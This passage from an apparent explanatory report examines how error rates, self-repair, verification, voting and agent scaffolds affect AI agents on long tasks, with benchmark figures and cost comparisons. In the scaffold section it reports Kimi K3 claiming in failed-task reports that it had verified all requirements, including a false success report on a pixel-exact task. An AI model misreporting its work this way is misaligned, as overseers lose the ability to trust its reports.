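Real steps also differ in difficulty. Suppose 99 steps succeed 99.9% of the time and one succeeds 40% of the time. The whole task then succeeds 36% of the time, almost the same as 100 steps at 99%, so the two cases can't be told apart by measuring only whole-task success. A better model for the easy steps would hardly help, while help with the hard step could raise the result to as much as 91%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes this argument about individual tokens, proposing that most of the risk comes from a small share of them and that the error rate on the rest approaches zero. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) found particular steps with unusually high error rates even in a puzzle with a million steps.

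Errors also cluster in particular runs. A model might make errors on 1% of steps overall. If the errors are independent, it completes 37% of 100-step tasks without one. If they all fall in a tenth of its runs, where it gets one step in ten wrong, about 90% of its runs have no errors. The formula therefore gives too low a success rate for a model whose errors cluster, if *p* is its average over all steps.

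*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that errors cluster in models that have to keep track of a changing state. The error rate was 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after an error. If one error ruins the task, only the 3.1% rate affects whether the run succeeds. The 8.9% rate matters when the agent can still recover. *The Horizon Gap*, a 2026 survey of long-running agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It finds that runs tend either to go well or to derail completely, and that researchers cannot yet reliably predict which.

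### How often do agents repair their own errors?

Many agents repair some of their errors, contrary to the assumption that errors are permanent. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,403 errors in 1,259 agent runs. Agents later repaired 54.8% of their errors in desktop tasks and 32.8% in web tasks, although different models did the two kinds of task. Half of the desktop repairs took two steps or fewer.

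On desktop tasks where all the models made errors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 64.4% of its errors and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 repaired 52.7%. If an agent makes errors on a share *e* of its steps and repairs a share *q* of them, its effective error rate is *e*(1 − *q*). With errors on 2% of steps, an agent would have a 50% chance of completing a task of about 97 steps at Sonnet's repair rate, 73 steps at Kimi's, and 34 steps if it repaired nothing. However, Sonnet also made more errors. Over all the desktop runs, it made 343 errors in 339 runs, while Kimi made 271 in 343. After repairs, Sonnet was left with about 0.35 errors per run and Kimi with about 0.31.

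Smaller models may be much worse at recovering from their mistakes. In *ReflectPO* (2026), Qwen3-8B recovered from 18.7% of its erroneous steps on two tests of tool use, as judged by another model. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models recovered from failures two to three times as often as other models on some benchmarks, but less often on one.

Repairing only some errors seems to help little. Duan and colleagues found that agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs in which they repaired every error, 18.0% in which they repaired only some, and 20.6% in which they repaired none. Both repair and completion may be more likely on easier tasks, so these figures don't show how much repair itself contributed. An unrepaired error often, but not always, prevents the agent from completing the task.

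### Do agents have a half-life?

The same compounding argument has led to a dispute about METR's measurements of task length. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. If so, the agent's 50% time horizon is its half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks.

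The model also predicts how long a task an agent can complete at higher reliability. The 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh and the 99% horizon a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80% horizons 4–6 times shorter than the 50% horizons across the AI models it tested, a somewhat steeper drop than the constant-rate model predicts.

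One reply, *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, explains the data without assuming that a task is a chain of steps. A Bradley–Terry score is a rating like a chess player's, and the post treats a task's length as its rating. In the plain form of that model, an agent with a 50% horizon of *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability *h*/(*h* + *t*). Its 80% horizon is a quarter of *h*, and it completes a third of tasks twice as long as *h*, whereas Ord's model predicts a quarter of them. On this view, agents fail long tasks more often because the tasks are harder, even if they don't contain more places to fail.

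In February 2026, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis had fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate rise or fall during a task, and found a falling rate for every model. With the typical fitted value, an agent would complete about 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, but its 99% horizon would be about 1/1,160 of its 50% horizon, compared with 1/70 under a constant rate. METR's curve fits about as well and gives a 99% horizon twenty times as long as the Weibull's, so Ord calls such horizons "deeply uncertain".

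The falling failure rate may come from the mixture of tasks. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of one kind of task and a 10% chance for another kind. With equal numbers of both, it completes 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, whereas Ord's original model predicts 25% for the two-hour tasks. The failure rate seems to fall even though it is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that METR-style curves cannot rule it out.

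Zhao then looked for the answer in repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant within tasks, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. In the example above, both figures are 41%. If the rate falls within tasks, the two-hour task should succeed more often. Zhao found no sign of a falling rate in METR's data. An earlier release of the data suggested a rising rate for the five strongest models, but in the later release that result disappeared when Zhao used only tasks on which METR had timed people. The test also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. If longer tasks are also harder per hour, the failure rate can seem to rise within tasks when it doesn't. Settling the question would require runs of the same task cut to several lengths.

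### A weaker model without help

Under the basic model, if a weaker model works alone and has twice the stronger model's error rate per step, its chance of success is roughly the square of the stronger model's. When the stronger model succeeds 90% of the time, the weaker one succeeds about 81% of the time. If the stronger model's success rate is 50%, the weaker one's is about 25%, and if it is 10%, the weaker one's is about 1%. Lyptus's estimate that open-weight models trail by one doubling of task length would correspond to this factor of two if the failure rate were constant. The evidence on repair suggests that the disadvantage could be larger for small models, which may leave more of their errors uncorrected.

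A scaffold can do little about missing skill, but it can shorten the record or start a fresh one, which may limit self-conditioning. It can most directly change the assumption that errors go unrepaired. Suppose a model makes errors on 2% of steps and the scaffold uses checks and retries to correct nine in ten of them. The effective error rate falls to 0.2%, and the half-success length rises from 34 steps to 346, five times that of an unaided model with 99% accuracy per step. This requires checks that detect the errors the model actually makes and a model that can get the step right on another attempt.

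## How can splitting, checking and repeating make up for a weaker model?

A scaffold can split a task into small calls, check each result and retry the failures, or repeat the work and choose among the answers. With these methods, a model that makes too many errors to finish a long task alone can sometimes finish it reliably. In the formulas, *p* is the chance that the model gets a step or a task right in one attempt.

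### Splitting

Splitting a task gives the model one narrow question per call, in a short prompt with no earlier errors to set off self-conditioning.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested how much this helps on two puzzles. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two rows of coloured pieces on a narrow board by sliding and jumping. The researchers put the best strategy in every prompt and barred outside tools, so the models only had to carry out the strategy.

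Pushkin and Abbé compared three ways for a model to solve a puzzle: writing the whole solution in one response, making as many moves as it could and then restarting from the position it had reached, and making each move in a separate call that contained only the current position. One call per move generally worked best. Restarting also keeps the record of earlier moves short, so they attribute most of the gain to isolating the moves. GPT-5.2, however, did better with restarts on the harder puzzles.

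Splitting also creates new work, because something has to combine the results. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study, compared five ways of dividing the job of working out value-added tax. The two arrangements with the broadest roles produced 49 and 56 wrong runs, and many of these first went wrong when an agent had to determine the jurisdiction. Two intermediate arrangements produced 34 wrong runs each. The finest split produced 46, and 39 of them first went wrong at the last step, where an agent had to reconcile the other results.

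Splitting fails when dividing the task requires an insight that the model lacks. In the restaurant example, suppose the scaffold had used a separate call to calculate each guest's share. Every call would return €3.33, which is correct to the nearest cent, and the total would still be €9.99. To fix this, the model would have to notice that someone must pay the leftover cent, which isn't apparent when it calculates a single share. A person or a stronger model could write that rule into the plan, but the result would then depend partly on their insight.

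### Checking each step

Suppose a verifier catches a wrong step with probability *d* and never rejects a correct one, and the scaffold retries every step the verifier catches. An attempt is correct with probability *p*, wrong but missed with probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), and wrong and caught with probability (1 − *p*)*d*. In the last case the step starts again, so only the other two outcomes can end it. The chance that it ends correctly is

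*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*d*).

With *p* = *d* = 0.9, success per step rises from 90% to 98.9%. This raises the chance of completing a 50-step task from about 0.5% to about 58%. Each step needs only 1.1 attempts on average, so the retries add little work.

Checking only the finished task would take far more work than checking every step. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time needs about 194 complete runs for one success. With a check after every step, it needs about 1.7 runs, which take as much work as 1.9 runs without those checks.

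The formula is simpler in terms of odds. A check that catches 90% of errors multiplies the odds of a correct step by ten, in this case from 9:1 to 90:1. The factor is the same for every model whose errors the check catches equally often. A weaker model with checks can therefore outperform a stronger model without them, but it still does worse than a stronger model with the same checks.

Real verifiers also reject some correct work. If the verifier in the example rejected one correct step in five, success per step would fall only slightly, to 98.6%, and success over 50 steps would fall to about 50%. The average number of attempts per step would rise to 1.37.

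More retries cannot make up for the errors a verifier misses. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the highest accuracy that retrying can reach as 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (*F*/*T*)), where *p* is the chance that a single attempt is correct, *F* is the chance that a wrong answer passes the verifier, and *T* is the chance that a correct one does. If a model is right 20% of the time and the verifier passes every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones, at most 71% of the accepted answers will be correct, however many attempts the model makes. A model that is right 75% of the time would do better with a single attempt and no verifier.

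*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found such a limit on HumanEval and MBPP, two programming benchmarks whose tests cover only part of what each program should do. Weaker models produced more false positives, or wrong programs that pass the tests. The researchers concluded that no number of retries would let a weak model match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong one. When they penalized false positives, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

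Asking the verifier again can even lower the share of accepted answers that are correct. In an example from *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, a model is right 40% of the time. The verifier passes 90% of the correct answers every time it is asked and rejects the other 10% every time. Of the wrong answers, 60% look convincing and have a 75% chance of passing on each call, while the rest have a 5% chance. With one call to the verifier, 56% of accepted answers are correct. If the scaffold takes the majority verdict of many calls, the convincing wrong answers always pass, and only 50% of accepted answers are correct. Repeated calls average out random variation in the verdicts, but they can't correct a verifier that is usually wrong about a particular answer.

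### Repeating with a good verifier

If the attempts are independent and the verifier makes no mistakes, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the chance of success on each attempt. A model with a 15% chance per attempt would reach about 80% in ten attempts.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on a large scale. The models it used are now long out of date, but the study separates two things that repetition needs, coverage and precision. Coverage is the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, and precision is how often the user can pick out a correct attempt.

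The researchers used two sets of math word problems, a set of formal proofs, a set of competitive programming problems and SWE-bench Lite, a collection of reported faults in real software. For the first four sets, the open-weight models Llama 3 8B and 70B produced 10,000 independent answers to each problem. For SWE-bench Lite, the open-weight DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct worked in a scaffold with tools for finding and editing code, and tried to fix each fault up to 250 times.

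DeepSeek's model fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fixed 43%.

The gain was large but much smaller than the formula predicts if every fault is equally difficult. If each attempt had a 15.9% chance of repairing any given fault, five attempts would have solved 58% of the faults and 250 would have solved practically all of them. Five attempts actually solved 29.6%. The model could repair some faults often and others almost never, so the first few attempts solved many of the easier faults and later attempts added fewer. The eight models of the older Pythia family solved no competitive programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

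Unlike the proofs and programs, the word problems had no automatic verifiers, so Brown and colleagues tried three ways to select an answer: a majority vote, a reward model (a model trained to score answers) and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. A majority vote cannot select a correct answer that turns up only once in a hundred attempts. On the harder set, the coverage of Llama 3 8B rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000, but the best result from any of the three selection methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

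These rare correct answers might have been lucky guesses. To check, the researchers read 105 solutions by Llama 3 8B that had reached the right answer on the easier set, and judged the reasoning valid in over 90% of them. A better verifier would therefore have had soundly reasoned solutions to select.

Some of the automatic tests were unreliable. In about 11% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, the same repair could pass the tests on one run and fail on another, although excluding these problems hardly changed the results. In competitive programming, the tests rejected supposedly correct solutions to 35 of the 122 problems that the team could check. The 56% figure also depends on using the benchmark's tests to identify the successful repair. A developer with a newly reported fault often has no test for it and would need another way to choose among the 250 candidates.

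### Voting without a verifier

If there is no verifier, the scaffold can ask several times and take the most common answer. With two possible answers and independent votes, the majority of five is correct with probability

*p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + 10*p*³(1 − *p*)².

At *p* = 80%, this gives 94%. At *p* = 40%, it gives 32%, so voting makes a model that is usually wrong less accurate. When the wrong answers are spread over many alternatives, the correct one can still win with less than half the votes.

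A team at Cognizant AI Lab and UT Austin built MAKER, a system based on voting. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* reports that MAKER solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Each model call handled one move. The prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position. The model returned the next move and the new position, which the scaffold put into the next prompt.

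MAKER samples answers until one is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each vote is correct with probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the correct answer wins with probability *p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*). This raises the odds of a correct answer to the power *k*. At *p* = 80%, the odds are 4 to 1, and a lead of three votes raises them to 64 to 1, or 98.5%. Reaching that lead takes 4.8 votes on average. A fixed panel of five uses slightly more votes but is right only 94% of the time, because it uses the same number on easy and disputed questions.

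If a model gets 0.1% of moves wrong, roughly the rate the team measured for short responses, its chance of making a million correct moves in a row without voting is practically zero. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes raises that chance to 35%, and requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. Each additional vote of lead allows a task about a thousand times as long at the same risk, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

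Voting works only if each call handles a small piece of the task. Two responses count as the same vote only when they match exactly, and long responses rarely do. By the team's cost formula, a model that gets 99% of moves right would cost more than 10,000 times as much to run with 1,000 moves per call as with one move per call.

To choose a model, the team measured error rates on a sample of moves and calculated what the full run would cost for a 95% chance of success. Fairly small models without extended reasoning had error rates comparable to more advanced reasoning models, at lower prices. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B had the lowest projected cost, but the team used OpenAI's closed gpt-4.1-mini for the run because the hosting service for the open-weight model was less reliable. They estimated that this choice saved thousands of dollars over the other closed models. The run took more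 than three million responses, at least three for each move.

MAKER also discards any response that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, and asks again. About 10% of responses longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong. Such responses were too rare to change the average error rate much, but discarding long or wrongly formatted responses reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Those moves are the main danger to a voting system. Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. In the wrong responses that the team published, the model mistook the bottom disk on one peg for the top one.

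Tower of Hanoi suits the method unusually well. A short program can solve it, and the team supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. The team defends this as a way to test execution separately from insight. Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) likewise states that MAKER "focuses on flawless execution of a known plan". In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, the team had gpt-4.1-mini propose ways to split up each problem and vote on them. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. Multiplication also has a well-known method, so this is only weak evidence that the approach would work on tasks where nobody knows the steps in advance.

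### When the same mistake comes back

The formulas for repeating and voting assume that attempts are independent. But a model that is right 80% of the time might answer the same four in five questions correctly on every attempt and always make the same mistake on the fifth. A majority vote over five attempts would then still be right 80% of the time, instead of the 94% expected from independent attempts. A perfect verifier would not help with the fifth question either, because it would reject the same wrong answer until the budget ran out. An imperfect verifier whose verdicts vary would probably accept the wrong answer eventually.

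A few such steps can stop a whole task, as in the puzzle Checkers Jumping. Pushkin and Abbé found that OpenAI's o4-mini got each Tower of Hanoi move wrong at most 8% of the time with up to 12 disks, so voting could correct its errors. In Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves. But with 12 or more pieces a side, it got a few moves wrong more than half of the time, so adding votes on those moves made the wrong answer more likely to win.

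Making one call per move therefore stopped working beyond 11 pieces a side, even with voting. The puzzle with 12 pieces a side takes only 168 moves, while gpt-4.1-mini had completed a million moves of Tower of Hanoi with voting, so the number of steps matters less here than the worst error rate on any single step. On o4-mini's hardest moves, the usual mistake was to drop a red piece when copying a long row of them.

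Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, restores some of the context that splitting removes. If the model's answers for a move differ, the scaffold prompts it to write out the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before. The scaffold keeps only the sequences that match the moves already made and takes a vote among them. With LEAD, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 13 pieces a side in 76% of runs. LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for simple voting.

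GPT-5.2's results show why the extra context helps. On its hardest move with 15 pieces a side, the model was correct half the time when it started from that position and every time when it started two moves earlier. Asking one narrow question per call had made this move harder.

Mixing different models may also help, since Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with largely different moves. But on knowledge questions, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to share their errors, especially when the models are accurate or have the same developer or base architecture.

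*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors can weaken a majority vote. When models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Many models may misunderstand the law in the same way because they share sources, whereas slips in copying a row of pieces may differ from model to model.

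Shared errors quickly reduce the value of extra votes. If the errors of *N* votes have an average correlation of *ρ*, the votes are worth about *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent votes. In an example from *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 2.6 independent attempts. The value can never exceed 1/*ρ*, so at a correlation of 0.1, as *Odds Law* (2026) notes, even a thousand votes are worth only about ten.

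*Model Capability Dominates* also tried to make attempts in a mathematics competition more independent by giving each one a different instruction, such as to try small cases first or to work backwards. This did not help, and the final score depended mainly on the model's accuracy in a single attempt.

Votes can still be useful when errors are correlated, if the scaffold accounts for the correlation. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a statistical model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. It used the fitted model to choose how many votes to require when accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are not equally harmful. Even a very large committee still makes some errors, but a well-chosen threshold can reduce the more harmful kind.

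### When is the cheaper model really cheaper?

Suppose a cheaper model costs *c* per attempt and succeeds with probability *p*, while a more expensive one costs *C* and succeeds with probability *P*. If a reliable verifier costs nothing and the scaffold retries until it succeeds, the average cost per solved task is *c*/*p* for the cheaper model and *C*/*P* for the more expensive one. The cheaper model costs less per solved task if *C*/*c* is greater than *P*/*p*. Since *P* cannot exceed 100%, this is true whatever the value of *P* if *p* is greater than *c*/*C*.

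AISI found that Opus 4.6 cost about 2.5 times as much per task as GLM-5.2, so GLM-5.2 would be cheaper per solved task if it succeeded more than 40% as often. Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro, so DeepSeek would be cheaper per solved task if it succeeded more than 2.2% of the time, even if Opus always succeeded. These costs come from tasks that both models in each pair always solved, and failed attempts at harder tasks may cost more.

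Prices vary less among the closed flagships. DoiT, a cloud services company that uses the same formula, cites costs of $1.04 per task for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Claude Fable 5 on one collection of benchmarks. If Claude Fable 5 solved every task, GPT-5.6 Sol would need a success rate above 38% to cost less per solved task.

The table shows the price ratio at which a cheaper model using each method costs the same as one attempt by a more expensive model with the same final success rate. The calculation assumes independent errors and leaves out the cost of checking.

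| Method | Cheaper model, one attempt | Final success rate | Break-even price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ten attempts, stopping at the first success | 15% | 80% | 5.4 |
| Ten attempts at the same time | 15% | 80% | 10 |
| Majority of five votes | 80% | 94% | 5 |
| Voting until one answer leads by three | 80% | 98.5% | 4.8 |
| Checking a step, with 90% of errors caught | 90% | 98.9% | 1.1 |

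Checking has the lowest break-even ratio because it repeats only the work that failed. But it needs a verifier for every step, and many tasks don't have one. MAKER's run had a break-even ratio of about three because each move took about three votes. The team calculated that more expensive reasoning models would have cost more in total even if they never made an error.

When checking is expensive, a more expensive model can cost less per solved task. Suppose an attempt costs $0.28 with a cheaper model that succeeds 15% of the time, and $12.50 with a more expensive model that succeeds 80% of the time. If checks are free, each solved task costs about $1.90 with the cheaper model and $15.60 with the more expensive one. If a person has to review every attempt at $5 each, those costs rise to about $35 and $22. The more expensive model costs less per solved task once a review costs more than about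 $2.50, because it produces fewer failed attempts to review.

Brown and colleagues made a comparison in dollars at the prices of 2024, using the same scaffold for every model on SWE-bench Lite.

| Model | Attempts per fault | Faults solved | Total cost | Cost per solved fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 | $0.12 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 | $0.54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 | $0.64 |

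An attempt with Claude cost about 24 times as much as one with DeepSeek's model. The total costs would have been equal if it had cost only about five times as much. DeepSeek's model would lose this advantage if the scaffold ran all 250 attempts on every fault. Each solved fault would then cost about $3.20, five times as much as with one attempt by Claude, though the 250 attempts solved about twice as many faults. DeepSeek's model also relied on the benchmark's tests to pick out its successful attempts. A user without such tests who chose one attempt at random would solve about 15.9% of the faults, the same as with a single attempt.

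The researchers also compared Llama 3 8B with the 70B version, giving each the same amount of computing, which allowed the smaller model more attempts. The smaller model always solved more word problems, in both the easier and harder sets, and more of the formal proofs. On competitive programming, the larger model was almost always the better use of computing power. As a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt approaches zero, the price advantage it needs to break even grows without limit, so no discount makes it economical on problems it cannot solve.

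## How much does the scaffold change a model's results?

In experiments that changed only the scaffold, the effect on a model's score ranged from almost nothing to more than 40 points on a 100-point scale. The large effects often occur when a scaffold loses information the model needs, such as an error message or its own earlier reasoning. Switching between well-built general-purpose scaffolds often changes the cost more than the score. Closed models gain from good scaffolds too, so better scaffolding does not necessarily bring open-weight models closer to the frontier.

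### SWE-agent and its editor

In an influential early experiment, *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) compared a scaffold of the same name, built to fix bugs in real software, with an ordinary Linux command line. On the command line, models had trouble making small edits and got no feedback when an edit was invalid. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo fixed 11.0% of the 300 bugs in SWE-bench Lite with the command line and a worked example, and 18.0% with SWE-agent. The average cost of a successful fix rose from $1.46 to $1.67.

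SWE-agent's file viewer shows 100 numbered lines at a time. Its editor replaces a range of lines with one command and displays the result. If an edit introduces a syntax error, the scaffold discards it and shows the model the error with an instruction to try again. Searches return a short list of matches, or an instruction to be more specific if there are more than 50. The scaffold shortens all but the last five tool results to a single line each.

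The researchers then changed one part at a time.

| Change to SWE-agent | Faults fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| Editor accepts edits with syntax errors | 15.0% |
| No special editor | 10.3% |
| Viewer shows 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer shows the whole file | 12.7% |
| No special search | 15.7% |
| Search shows matches one by one | 12.0% |
| Full tool results stay in the record | 15.0% |
| No worked example | 16.3% |

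One percentage point is only three faults, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. An extra tool can do harm. When a search tool showed matches one by one, the model tended to go through all of them, sometimes until it ran out of budget or space in its context window. The editor's error messages matter because failed edits tended to lead to more failed edits. An attempt to edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but this fell to 57.2% after one failure.

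Yang and colleagues also tried SWE-agent with Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, open-weight models of early 2024, but both performed poorly as agents. Llama 3 could take in only about 8,000 tokens at once, too few to hold a record of many turns.

### Is it the scaffold or luck?

A model's score also varies between runs of the same tasks in the same scaffold. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) used such repeat runs as a control. The study ran seven models, including open-weight Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM models and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5, in three scaffolds (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent). All seven attempted the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and four also attempted a larger set of 445.

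On the hardest tasks, switching the scaffold changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as rerunning them with the scaffold unchanged. Switching the model changed 26%. No scaffold was consistently best. On the larger set, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

This near tie is surprising because mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line, and in the 2024 results GPT-4 Turbo scored seven points lower when limited to one. Newer models may no longer need a special editor and file viewer, but this comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks.

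Liu and Han did find differences for particular pairings of model and scaffold. The open-weight Qwen3.8-27B fixed 70.1% of the larger set in OpenCode, 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent. OpenCode's lower score is probably due to a limit on the length of a single response. Claude Code prompts the model to continue when it reaches the limit, but OpenCode does not. 34 OpenCode runs ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. On the 45 hardest tasks, however, OpenCode was the best scaffold for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which solved 27 in each of two runs, compared with 21 and 20 in mini-SWE-agent.

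After these switches, no open-weight model matched Claude Opus 5.5, which solved 36 to 38 of the 45 tasks with each scaffold.

For some models, the choice of scaffold affected cost more than score. GLM-5.3-Flash cost about 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in success rate. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every step, compared with about 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But the scaffold with the shortest instructions doesn't always use the fewest tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and the growing record of those steps made mini-SWE-agent use the most tokens.

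All three of these scaffolds are general-purpose coding tools. Scaffolds built for one kind of task have a clearer advantage. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, including the open-weight DeepSeek V3 and R1, on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. On two of the benchmarks, one for reproducing scientific papers and one for repairing software, it compared a specialised scaffold with a general one. The specialised scaffold was more accurate in 20 of 24 comparisons. The general scaffolds were usually cheaper, but substantially less accurate.

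### Some models need a particular scaffold

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reported larger differences. The study combined four scaffolds with two closed and three open-weight models, and covered general computer tasks, professional tasks in fields such as business and life science, and Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. The table gives the percentage of the 63 Terminal-Bench tasks that each combination solved.

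| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 (closed) | GPT-6 Astra (closed) | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1 | 49.2 | 41.3 | 11.1 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9 | 52.4 | 42.9 | 17.5 | 9.5 |
| PI | 30.2 | 60.3 | 31.7 | 11.1 | 6.3 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3 | 54.0 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

Claude is ahead of GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands but 30 points behind it in PI. The researchers ran each combination of model and scaffold once, so many of the smaller differences, such as Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands, may be noise. Claude's drop from 36 solved tasks in OpenHands to 19 in PI is hard to attribute to chance.

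The scaffold also greatly affected cost. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it solved fewer tasks. The cost per solved task was about $8 in PI and $38 in DeepSeek Harness.

Li and colleagues read the records of matched runs to find out why the pairings differed. In one sample, the models began 180 of 192 responses to errors without prompting from the scaffold. The scaffold's main contribution was alerting the model to errors. In one task, Kimi K3 sent a script to an image editor, which kept waiting for more input. PI sets no time limit on commands by default, so the model received nothing until the task's 40-minute deadline. In openJiuwen, the command timed out after 300 seconds, and Kimi found the mistake and finished the task in 11 minutes.

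OpenHands has a different weakness. It ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action, which happened 55 times across the study. In 48 of those runs, Kimi kept sending an edit command without its required content. Kimi avoided this error in openJiuwen, which has separate commands for writing and editing files. openJiuwen also resumes a response that was cut off by the length limit. It did so in 100 runs, 48 of which earned at least partial credit. These recoveries support Liu and Han's explanation for Qwen's poor results in OpenCode.

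Prompting the model to check its work helped much less. openJiuwen asks the model to recheck all the requirements before it finishes but doesn't supply a verifier, and the recheck did not decide the outcome in any of the matched pairs the researchers read. Kimi failed 45 Terminal-Bench tasks in openJiuwen. It wrote a final report for 35 of them and claimed in every report that it had verified all the requirements. In one task, Kimi had to reproduce the video output of a game console exactly. It compared two different frames, found no mismatch and reported success, although 123 of 61,440 pixels were wrong. The recheck used the same faulty comparison.

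Two other studies also found that some models do much better in particular scaffolds. *When Agents Fail* (2026) tested four models in four scaffolds on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, with four runs per task. MiniMax M3 scored 18 points higher in OpenCode than in DeepAgents, while DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview had its highest average in DeepAgents. Because these figures average four runs, they are less likely to be due to chance than Li and colleagues' single-run results.

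*Harness-Bench* (2026) compared seven scaffolds. On general tasks, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models, but 39.2 points for a Qwen model. On tasks that involved images or other media, Kimi scored 28.1 in OpenAI's Codex and 72.7 in OpenClaw.

### Does a good scaffold close the gap?

On hard tasks, closed models remain well ahead even when each model uses its best scaffold. In Li and colleagues' results for Terminal-Bench 4, the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 10 points in DeepSeek Harness and by 29 in PI. With each model in its best scaffold, the lead was about 17 points. The same comparison gives a lead of only about 4.5 points on the general computer tasks and about 3.5 on the professional tasks. The gap is similarly small on Harness-Bench's general tasks, where the best score was 73.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70.3 for GLM-5.3.

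An open-weight model in a scaffold that suits it can beat a closed model in one that doesn't. GLM-5.3 solved 42.9% of the Terminal-Bench tasks in DeepSeek Harness, more than Claude Opus 5 did in either DeepSeek Harness or PI. But a suitable scaffold doesn't help much when the model lacks the ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro never solved more than six of the 63 tasks, even in its own developer's scaffold.

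It isn't clear whether weaker models depend more on the scaffold. Li and colleagues report that Harness-Bench found they do, but in their own Terminal-Bench results, changing the scaffold made the most difference to Claude Opus 5, one of the two strongest models. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi-K2.7-Code on AI research tasks in three scaffold settings, and the models ranked in the same order in all three. Kimi's average over three runs, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.055 when it moved from Claude Code to its own scaffold, and GPT-5.5's rose by 0.019 with the same change. The best of three runs changed little, so the right scaffold mainly made Kimi more consistent.

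### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

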